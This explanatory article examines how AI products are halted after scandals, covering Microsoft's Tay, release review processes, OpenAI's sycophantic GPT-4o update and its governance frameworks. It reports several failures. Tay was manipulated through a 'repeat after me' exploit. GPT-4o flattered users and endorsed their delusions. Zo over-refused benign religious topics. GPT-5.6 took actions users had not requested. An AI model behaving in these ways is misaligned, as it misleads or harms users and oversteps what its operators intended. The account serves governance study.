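# How public controversy halts AI products and projects, and how developers govern release and respond to incidents

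## What is stopped when an AI product causes a scandal

Companies sometimes switch off all or part of a public artificial intelligence (AI) product after it insults people, states falsehoods or takes actions that nobody requested. A halt is a decision to stop offering, using or developing all or part of an AI system, whether for hours or permanently. It may remove a single function of a chatbot for a few weeks, end a product, or stop work on a model that the public has never used. News reports often describe all of these by saying that a company "pulled the plug" on its AI, so readers can mistake the loss of one Twitter account for the end of a technology. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, lasted about 16 hours in March 2016, but most of the work behind it continued.

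### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the speech of Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter and the messaging apps GroupMe and Kik. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) reported that the company had built Tay from public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. It also reported that such bots were still research projects that might never become products for sale. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users, and wanted to find out whether the idea would work in a very different culture.

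Microsoft tested Tay before releasing it. In *Learning from Tay's introduction*, Peter Lee, the head of research, wrote that his staff had put in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions. Users could see some of the filtering, since questions about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, drew a safe, prewritten reply. But Lee described the stress tests as a way to make talking with Tay a positive experience, which is a different aim from finding out what a hostile crowd could do with it. He said the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about the type that occurred.

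Tay's engineers intended it to learn language patterns from its conversations and use them in later ones. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that a few hours after the launch, someone posted a link to the account on 4chan, a message board popular with trolls, and urged readers to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Many of them used a "repeat after me" function, which made Tay post whatever they typed. Tay also posted offensive replies that users had not dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* also attributed some, but not all, of the offensive posts to users asking Tay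 to repeat them.

Microsoft first deleted individual tweets, Digital Trends reported, and then turned off the bot. Just after midnight on 24 March, Tay posted a farewell about needing sleep. It had tweeted more than 96,000 times by then, according to eWeek. In its first statement, Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users and mentioned "adjustments". In an apology on 25 March, Lee took full responsibility for failing to foresee the attack and wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft could "better anticipate malicious intent that conflicts with our principles and values". He did not explain what the vulnerability was, as the BBC's *Tay* pointed out at the time.

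Tay came back by mistake five days later. Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Malfunctioning Chatbot Briefly Returns To Twitter* reports that the account started posting again at about 8 a.m. GMT on 30 March. *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) describes a loop in which the bot wrote "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second into the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. It also tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. Microsoft took the bot offline again, made the account private and blamed a researcher's error. NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter* quoted its explanation that staff had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing. The people repairing the bot evidently still had a working connection to its public account.

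A few hours later, Microsoft presented new tools for building chatbots at its developer conference. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said there that Tay had fallen short of the company's principles and was going back to the "drawing board", according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards*. Microsoft never released Tay to the public again. A year later, *One year after Tay, Microsoft is still big on bots* (Wheelwright, 2017) quoted Xuedong Huang, a senior Microsoft AI researcher, as saying "Tay is gone".

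Observers disagreed about why Tay failed. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* criticised news stories that ignored the organised campaign and claimed Tay reflected online conversation in general. Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online abuse, argued that a bot that learns to talk on Twitter will learn some abuse, and that Microsoft should have planned for it. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) argues more broadly that software that changes in response to the public always has this weakness, so its developers should expect unforeseen behaviour. Both explanations can be true. The campaign explains why Tay failed so quickly, but Microsoft chose the repeat function, the live learning and the platform, and XiaoIce's success in China was weak evidence of how Twitter users would treat an American counterpart.

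### The levels at which a halt can occur

In December 2016, about eight months after Tay's brief return, Microsoft released a successor, Zo, which it said ran on the same technology as XiaoIce and its Japanese chatbot Rinna. Zo lasted until 2019. XiaoIce also continued, and Microsoft spun it off as a separate company in 2020. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later said that the lesson of Tay was to get serious about AI safety and ethics and not to give up on such work. Mollman (2023), in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, suggests that the failure even helped Microsoft move quickly into its partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Scott had an obvious interest in telling the story that way, but Microsoft did invest $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, which supports the main point.

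A company can stop an AI system at any of six levels.

| Level | What a halt removes | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | One reply, post or image | The system that produced it, which may produce the same again |
| Feature | One function, such as "repeat after me" | The rest of the product |
| Product | The app, website or account that people use | The model inside it, and other products that use that model |
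| Model | The trained program that generates replies, wherever it is in use | Products that can switch to a different model |
| Training run | The computation that would create or improve a model | Models and products already in use |
| Project | The staff, budget and plan for a line of work | Other teams' work on the same technology |

The levels depend on one another in one direction. A project funds training runs, a training run produces a model, and a model may support a dozen products, each with several features. Deleting a tweet therefore does not change the model that wrote it. Closing a product leaves the model, which cost far more to make, available for later products. Stopping a training run prevents a future model but does not affect current users. Halting a model disrupts customers the most, because every product that relies on it fails at once unless a substitute is ready.

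Most halts affect only one level, such as a feature, a product or a training run. Google paused a feature in 2024, the Gemini chatbot's generation of images of people, and OpenAI halted training runs in 2026. Tay is harder to classify because it learned while in use, so taking it off Twitter stopped both a public product and what was in effect a training run.

### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

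The right level for a halt depends on where the bad output came from. Four things shape what a present-day chatbot writes.

The developer first trains a model on a very large body of text until it can reproduce the patterns in that text, including those in racist, sexual and false passages that nobody removed. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* explains such replies as word association, in which the software could identify "the Holocaust" as a noun and connect it with material from its training and later conversations without understanding the event.

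The developer then refines the model for particular tasks and styles of response, a stage called post-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports that capability gains increasingly come from this stage. Staff may give the model examples of good answers, or reward the replies that human raters prefer. Mistakes here can make a model worse even when the underlying data hasn't changed. For instance, if the rewards favour agreement with the user, the model may learn to endorse a user's false or hateful premise.

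Developers can also change the system prompt, a set of standing instructions they give the chatbot before the user's message. Staff can rewrite it in minutes without retraining anything, so a change can quickly fix an incident or cause one. Laptop Mag's *Think Grok is bad?* found it somewhat reassuring that system prompts constrain Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, whereas Tay learned directly from Twitter users. NYU Tandon's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content* records that an update still caused Grok to post antisemitic replies and praise Hitler. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the university's Center for Responsible AI, said that the technology had changed since Tay but the problem remained similar, and that technical safeguards need policies and human oversight alongside them.

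Last, an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it, either against a list of banned terms or with a second model that scores the text. A filter can fail by letting offensive text through or by blocking harmless text, and Zo's filtering failed in both ways. In 2017 Zo told a reporter that the Qur'an was violent. By 2018 it was refusing any mention of the Qur'an, the Torah or the Middle East, though it would still discuss Christianity. IEEE Spectrum notes that if a user kept pressing a sensitive subject, Zo might reply "im better than u bye" and leave. Refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal, and it is a common side effect of repairing a product in a hurry.

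Tay also ran into trouble because it kept learning from users after release. Harvard University's *Tay* concludes that Microsoft did not carefully screen users' tweets before the bot learned from them. Miller and colleagues explain that this kind of learning makes faults hard to repair, because the program keeps rewriting itself while developers try to study it. Conventional software stays the same after release, so someone who knows the code can usually trace an error to its cause. Most current chatbots avoid the problem because their models stay the same between updates.

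Developers now combine safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. A public scandal therefore often involves several failures, and a company that fixes one may not have found the rest.

### Kinds of halt, and who can order them

A restriction blocks some users or countries, or disables some features or uses, while the rest of the product keeps running. Microsoft's narrowest option was to switch off Tay's "repeat after me" feature, which would have stopped the dictated abuse but not the replies about Gervais and the Holocaust. The AI expert Azeem Azhar, quoted in Fortune (2016), suggested going further, with a blacklist of words, a narrower range of replies or manual moderation. Miller and colleagues call human monitoring in the first 24 hours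 a minimum professional standard and believe it would have kept the offensive tweets from the public. But Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute, so moderators could have kept up only if Microsoft had slowed the bot drastically.

A rollback replaces a faulty version of a model with an earlier one. It works well when an update introduced the fault. Returning Tay to its launch-day state would have erased what it had learned, but the same users could have taught it the same things again that day.

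Withdrawal removes a whole product or model from public access and may be temporary. Permanent abandonment means the developer has given up on bringing it back, which outsiders may recognise only in retrospect. Microsoft withdrew Tay on 24 March for "adjustments". A day later, Lee set a condition for its return but gave no date and no test that anyone outside the company could apply. Within a year, Microsoft was speaking of Tay in the past tense.

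The developer can order a halt at every level. A business customer, meaning a company that builds its product on another company's model, can remove its own product or change supplier, but it cannot stop the model. Microsoft was in this position in February 2023, when its new Bing search ran on OpenAI's technology. It could have withdrawn Bing's chat function, but ChatGPT would have kept running. A hosting platform, such as a social network, an app store or a cloud provider, controls a route to the public. Twitter could have suspended Tay's account against Microsoft's wishes, but Tay would still have been available on Kik and GroupMe.

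Courts and governments act through legal orders. A court usually issues one at the request of someone who claims an injury, and a government agency needs a law that gives it the power. These orders generally apply only within the issuer's borders, so one that removes a product from an entire country may only restrict where the developer can offer it, and users elsewhere may notice nothing.

### What sets off a halt

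Press coverage of AI scandals often lumps together events that call for different responses. The most familiar kind is offensive or false output, such as Tay's Holocaust denial or the factual error that Google's chatbot Bard made in a demonstration in February 2023. The company lost $100 billion in market value after Bard's error, according to Mollman. Such output can do wide damage without any particular victim, and the remedy is to change the data, the post-training, the system prompt or the filters.

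A chatbot can also harm identifiable people. Tay called Quinn a "whore". A person in that position may have her own complaint against the developer, which switching off the product does not settle. The tweet soon disappeared from Tay's account, but Quinn had already shared a screenshot.

A company's reason for acting can also differ from the event that the press reports. Miller and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft shut Tay down because of the tweets or because of the outcry over them. They suggest that Microsoft may have left the bot running to keep learning from the experiment, until outside pressure forced it to stop. Microsoft's statements do not settle the question. However, Microsoft deleted some tweets before it shut Tay down, so its staff had already noticed individual tweets by then.

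A model acting outside its instructions is another kind of failure. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, might enter a computer system without permission, and a word filter would not help because everything the agent wrote could be polite and accurate. Tay repeated what users told it to repeat and learned from conversation as its engineers had planned, so it did not fail in this way, although Business Insider wrote that it "infamously went rogue". Its return on 30 March was a human mistake. A model may exceed its instructions during testing, before there is any product to withdraw, which is why OpenAI's pauses in 2026 affected models in development rather than a public chatbot.

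## How developers decide whether a system is ready for release

A developer can stop a model most easily before anyone outside the company has used it. The decision is made in a release review, the tests and approvals that a model or feature must pass before users get it. Updates to existing products also need review, and these updates are frequent. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after it put the model into ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review process for these updates in unusual detail, because one of them had gone badly wrong.

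### The steps of a review

A review usually includes automated evaluations. Staff run the new model on fixed sets of prompts, and a program, often another model, grades the answers. These tests are easy to repeat and good at catching a decline in mathematics or coding ability, but they measure only what their designers thought to include. They also become less useful as models improve. By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test for forbidden content, so the test could no longer distinguish a better model from a worse one. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with that model, OpenAI said it would soon publish results only from a harder set of longer conversations.

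Tests built from hard cases don't measure how often the public will see a bad answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on prompts built around cases that existing models had handled badly, so the model's score of 0.982 on hateful content doesn't mean that 1.8% of its everyday answers are hateful. To estimate the everyday rate, OpenAI takes past conversations with the previous model, has the new model rewrite the last reply and labels the results automatically. This simulation forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models in that release, would break the harassment policy. The estimate doesn't account for the filters around the model. When OpenAI checked the method against real traffic from the previous model, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. Because the simulation reuses old conversations,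 it can't show what people will try with the new model.

Automated graders also make mistakes. Human reviewers agreed 75% of the time with the grader that checked GPT-5's answers for factual errors. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the reviewers did.

Experienced staff also talk to the model, in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". They can notice a change of tone that no one has written a test for. But a few people can't cover many subjects, and they will probably miss a fault that appears once in thousands of conversations. Their impressions are hard to weigh against test scores.

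Safety evaluations check whether a model will produce content that the developer forbids. At OpenAI in early 2025, these tests were launch-blocking, meaning that a failure alone was enough to stop a release. Most covered direct harm by malicious users, and others covered subjects such as suicide and health. The company also tested for false statements and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. The most capable models faced extra tests of whether they could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

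In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Microsoft's tests of Tay were friendlier and did not do this well enough. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for frontier models and products that introduced new risks, so a routine update might not receive any. For GPT-5.6, the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects. Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible and how an attacker would cause it, but it gives little indication of how often ordinary users will encounter it. A search that finds nothing may only mean that the attackers needed more time.

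Next, the developer runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one, and staff compare the two groups' ratings, preferences and patterns of use. This can reveal that people dislike a change that did well in internal tests. But it often misses harmful behavior that users enjoy, and one disastrous conversation among thousands barely changes an average rating.

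Someone with authority then approves the release, delays it or asks for more evidence. After approval, the developer can release the model to a growing share of users while staff watch for problems. A gradual rollout may reveal failures too rare to show up in earlier tests, but only after customers run into them.

### How rare failures get through

Suppose a chatbot gives one offensive answer per 100,000, and every test prompt has the same independent chance of producing one. Even a careful and honest test of 10,000 prompts would have about a 90% chance of finding none ((1 − 1/100,000)^10,000). To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer would need about 300,000 prompts, since (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 is about 5%. If the chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, about 1,000 of them will be offensive.

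Comparing two versions of a model takes even larger samples. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol forecast a rise in forbidden sexual content from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%. In a sample of 10,000 replies, that would mean about seven cases instead of five, a difference that chance could easily produce. OpenAI had enough data for the rise to be statistically significant under a fairly lenient test, but it released the model because the rate remained low. At the hypothetical volume of 100 million replies a day, the rise would add 20,000 violations daily before any filtering.

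These estimates are too optimistic when some users are hostile, because those users choose the prompts most likely to make the system fail. If one prompt in 1,000 came from someone trying to provoke the chatbot, and 1% of those attempts succeeded, 100 million daily prompts would include 100,000 attempts and 1,000 successes, doubling the number of offensive answers. At those odds, a single person who makes 300 separate attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

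Attackers also learn from one another. Once someone posts a prompt that works, as happened on 4chan with Tay's "repeat after me" function, the success rate for people who copy it may approach 100%. Testing on a sample of ordinary past conversations would not reveal this risk. Developers therefore need red-teaming as well as large random samples, and they can't combine the two results into a single reliable failure rate.

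### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described its review because of a failure involving sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Hostile users had nothing to do with it.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. For the April update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

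An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the ratings make up a tenth of the total, the frank answer scores 0.7 points higher overall (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2). If they make up half, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1), and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody asked for it. The real system had more signals, and OpenAI did not publish their weights.

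Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

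OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included the same thumbs-up ratings that had just helped train the model, and a sycophantic model would be expected to win users' approval.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected users to find the change subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports of ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. It told a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Another user said that after an hour of conversation,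 ChatGPT insisted they were a divine messenger. These individual reports can't show how common such answers were, but about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Staff watched the early results for two days, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

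The system prompt may also have been part of the cause. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". This is compatible with the company's explanation about rewards, but makes it harder to say how much each change contributed.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In its postmortem of 2 May, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination (inventing facts), deception, reliability and personality. It said it would do so based on imperfect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. In some cases, it planned to add an "alpha" stage for volunteers to give feedback.

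OpenAI did add a sycophancy test. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, reports scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. The A/B figures are somewhat better evidence than the test scores, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader marked the test, the model may have learned to score well with that grader. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) describes a further update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80%.

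There is less evidence that bad behaviour now blocks a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5's main model even though it did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate and sexually exploitative content. The company judged the sexual failures to be of low severity, noted that another of its models did about as badly on threatening hate, and said it would make improvements. GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to take actions the user hadn't asked for during coding tasks, but OpenAI released it because the absolute rate was low. Neither decision proves that OpenAI broke the promise, since a launch-blocking test can still allow small declines, but outsiders can't tell how large a decline would block a launch.

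The GPT-5.6 card has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may measure it under another heading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on hallucination, mental health and deceiving users, so the company does test several of the behaviours it named in 2025. The best sign that such tests can stop a release is a September 2026 Reuters report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

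Georgetown Law wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes for sycophancy and had not arranged an independent check. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. OpenAI has kept its promise to test for sycophancy, but outsiders still can't confirm that a tester's unease would delay an ordinary ChatGPT update.

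### Who can approve or delay a release

Georgetown Law also asked who had approved the GPT-4o update. OpenAI named no one in either of its accounts. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published nine days before the rollout began, does set formal rules for models that might be extremely dangerous.

Under those rules, staff send their test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards, but the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision and may make it without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

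The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board ranks above the chief executive on these matters. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand information, and the full board can reverse them. In 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that the committee would belong to the nonprofit and could require safety measures, including halting a release.

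The committee has used some of this power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested delays to models. He said its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that the company had not resisted. His testimony shows that the committee is more than a formality, but he did not say which models it delayed or why. The group also points out that the committee's members work part-time, and it found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired staff to help them oversee the company.

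Other developers also left the decision with executives or internal bodies in the frameworks they published in 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave it to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and an outside trust. Microsoft's policy assigned it to executive officers or their delegates, and Meta's to a leadership team. Google DeepMind required approval from an internal governance body whose members it did not name. xAI said it would make individual staff members responsible for particular risks.

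The frameworks resemble one another partly because the companies borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the features that such policies share, along with commitments to stop development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. Companies with similar frameworks do not necessarily follow similar practices. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral.

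### What safety frameworks leave out

A company can fully follow its safety framework and still release a chatbot that insults people. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three abilities that could cause such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. An earlier version also included persuasion, but the 2025 version moved it to the company's general rules on model behaviour and its investigations of misuse.

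The framework covers minor updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability. The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT more flattering without such an increase, so it was very unlikely to need the Safety Advisory Group's attention.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. It has a lower threshold, covering risks such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI uses to mean things like election interference and organised influence campaigns. OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Racist jokes, sexual replies and false statements about a celebrity would ordinarily fall outside both documents, although OpenAI's separate plan for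 responding to incidents is broader.

The other companies' 2025 frameworks also lacked a procedure for deciding whether a chatbot was too offensive to release. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's concentrated on weapons and on AI that could automate AI research, and Microsoft's covered weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous systems. Google DeepMind's included harmful manipulation, but only at a scale that could cause severe harm. xAI's dealt with malicious use and loss of control, and came closest to covering ordinary behaviour by limiting how often a model could give dishonest answers in one test.

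There is a reasonable argument for setting the thresholds so high. OpenAI says it wants the most severe risks to receive attention in proportion to their size, and a committee that had to rule on every offensive output would have less time for biological weapons. But everything below the thresholds gets a weaker process. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI admitted that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the risks it tracked. Harms below the thresholds can still be serious. Georgetown Law cites a *New York Times* investigation into a man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who formed a romantic attachment to ChatGPT and died after charging at police with a knife. A single death, whatever the chatbot's part in it, is far below either of OpenAI's thresholds.

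Companies instead check for offensive output in ordinary product review, using the content tests, hands-on sessions and A/B trials described above. To find out whether a company did this, a reader should look for those results in the system card, because passing the company's safety framework doesn't show that the model was tested for offensive output.

Even for the risks they cover, the frameworks work only if the company follows them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Preparedness Framework no longer fitted its newest systems. Most of the text dated from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging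 Face breach*).

### Staged release and learning from public use

No review catches every fault, so a developer also has to decide how many people to expose at once to those that remain. In a staged release, the developer gives the system to a limited group and widens access only if the results are good. The stages can begin inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, use by staff and release to the public, with different protections at each stage. OpenAI also continued testing GPT-5.6 during a limited preview before making it widely available.

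Releasing a system in stages reduces the damage from a mistake without delaying its discovery much. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, and its new version gives one offensive answer per 100,000. If only 1% of traffic goes to the new version, users will see about ten offensive answers a day instead of 1,000. The new version will still produce 300,000 answers in a little over seven hours, enough for a 95% chance of at least one offensive answer. Someone still has to notice it, so each stage needs to last long enough for users to complain and for staff to read the complaints.

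OpenAI rolled out the sycophantic version of GPT-4o gradually, but it reached everyone in about a day, and the company needed two more days to recognise the problem. If OpenAI had held the rollout at 1% of its 500 million weekly users over that weekend, about 5 million people would have had that version.

Early users can also be unrepresentative of the public. Volunteers for an alpha test are likely to be enthusiasts, and a preview limited to trusted partners excludes the hostile users whose behaviour a developer most needs to see. A preview without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a public launch will go well. Tests with small groups may also miss harms that build up over weeks, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

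The case for wide public use starts from those limitations. Hundreds of millions of people will use a product in ways its developer didn't imagine. OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o failure was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier. Tests based on the older habits would not have covered the resulting harm. Under its general approach, which it calls "iterative deployment", OpenAI starts with cautious settings and adjusts them as it learns from real use. It also argues that delay can do harm. GPT-5.6 was better at finding and repairing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so in OpenAI's view broad access gave defenders time to fix their systems before attackers caught up.

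That last argument applies to a model with a clear protective use, but it does much less to justify releasing a new chatbot personality to everyone in a day. The argument about unexpected uses is stronger, but it is more a reason to reach a wide variety of people than to reach everyone at once. A random 1% of ChatGPT's users would have included many who wanted personal advice. Ratings from a larger group would have been just as favorable, so OpenAI would still have needed a measure of sycophancy or a rule that let worried testers stop the rollout.

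Finding faults through public use also means that some users are harmed by them first. A developer can restore an older model in 24 hours, but it can't undo a decision that someone made on the faulty model's advice. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed the people who received such advice in April 2025. The company published its two explanations on its website, and neither mentions contacting those users directly.

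## How public criticism leads to a decision to stop

People outside the company may be the first to notice a fault that gets past a release review. Their complaints sometimes end a product within days and sometimes change nothing for years. To find out why, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, compared 40 campaigns against automated systems. By the time they wrote, organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the other 16.

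### Forty campaigns

The researchers define abandonment as a decision to stop designing, developing or using a system because of the harm it does or could do. A halt for repairs therefore doesn't count as abandonment. They use "algorithms" to cover simple handwritten rules as well as machine learning.

The researchers started with cases they knew from earlier research and added others from web searches, activists and academic colleagues. They also read every incident posted before 2024 in three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and Not My AI, which covers Latin America. A case qualified if an organisation had abandoned the system or if critics had called for it to do so. From these, they picked 40 that covered many fields and had enough public documents to build a timeline. They stopped when they found no new kinds of events in additional cases.

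Sixteen of the campaigns took place outside the United States. Most of the systems served governments, police forces, hospitals or landlords. Only four were chatbots or text generators: Tay, Meta's Galactica, the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa, and the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, whose maker disabled it 20 days after launch.

### The six phases

Johnson and colleagues sorted the events in their timelines into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. A campaign can skip or repeat phases.

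The chatbot Tessa went through these stages unusually fast. The US National Eating Disorders Association launched it in February 2022. In May 2023, National Public Radio reported that the association had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and planned to send people to Tessa instead. Five days later, an activist posted screenshots of the bot giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. The post went viral, and a vice-president of the association accused the activist of lying, then deleted and retracted the comment. Two days after the post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down.

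Discovery can mean learning that a system does harm, as with Tessa, or learning that it exists at all. In February 2017, Pittsburgh began testing a program that predicted where crime would occur, but the public heard about it only in October 2018, when researchers published a paper.

In the diagnosis phase, critics gather evidence by testing the system's output or investigating the decisions behind it. In Tessa's case, a few screenshots were enough evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and home-care nurses had to fill out assessments to estimate how a proposed formula would affect 1,200 patients.

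Critics then spread their findings, usually online or through the press. Oregon's human services department had spent four years testing a tool to predict child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a story about such tools. A US senator asked the department about racial bias, and within two weeks of the story it decided to stop.

Dialogue begins when the owner answers its critics, which can take years. Some owners attacked the evidence or the person presenting it, and several, including Tessa's, later withdrew their denials under public pressure.

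The owner can then repair the system, leave it alone or abandon it, unless a court or government decides first. Many owners tried repairs before giving up. Owners chose most of the abandonments themselves, though few explained their reasons in public. Abandonments enforced by courts or government agencies took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before winning a settlement. But people usually sue after an owner has refused to act, so the disputes that reached court were probably already the hardest to resolve.

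Johnson and colleagues use "death" for what happens after the decision to stop. Most owners did not revisit the decisions their systems had already made, although British exam boards withdrew and reissued the grades an algorithm had assigned students in 2020. An abandoned product can also stay in use elsewhere. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a crime-prediction program, its maker changed the company's name to Geolitica and kept selling to other cities. The researchers counted a system as abandoned if at least one user had stopped using it, so some of the 24 were still running.

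### What makes a system fall faster

Public criticism halted consumer products sooner than it halted systems that organisations used on other people. Someone who uses a chatbot can see its bad answers and complain or stop using it, whereas someone scanned by a facial recognition camera may never find out.

Stand-alone products were also easier to drop, because a company can usually take a chatbot offline without replacing it. By contrast, when US courts ruled that formulas for allocating home care were illegal, officials had to quickly create a new process and train people to run it.

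Another factor was whether outsiders could test the system. The Gender Shades audit measured racial and gender gaps in the accuracy of commercial facial recognition, and many organisations cited it when they suspended sales or use of the technology. Jordan's government has refused to disclose the 57 indicators that its Takaful programme uses to rank poor families for cash aid. Human Rights Watch investigated Takaful from 2021 and published its findings in June 2023, but the programme was still running when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

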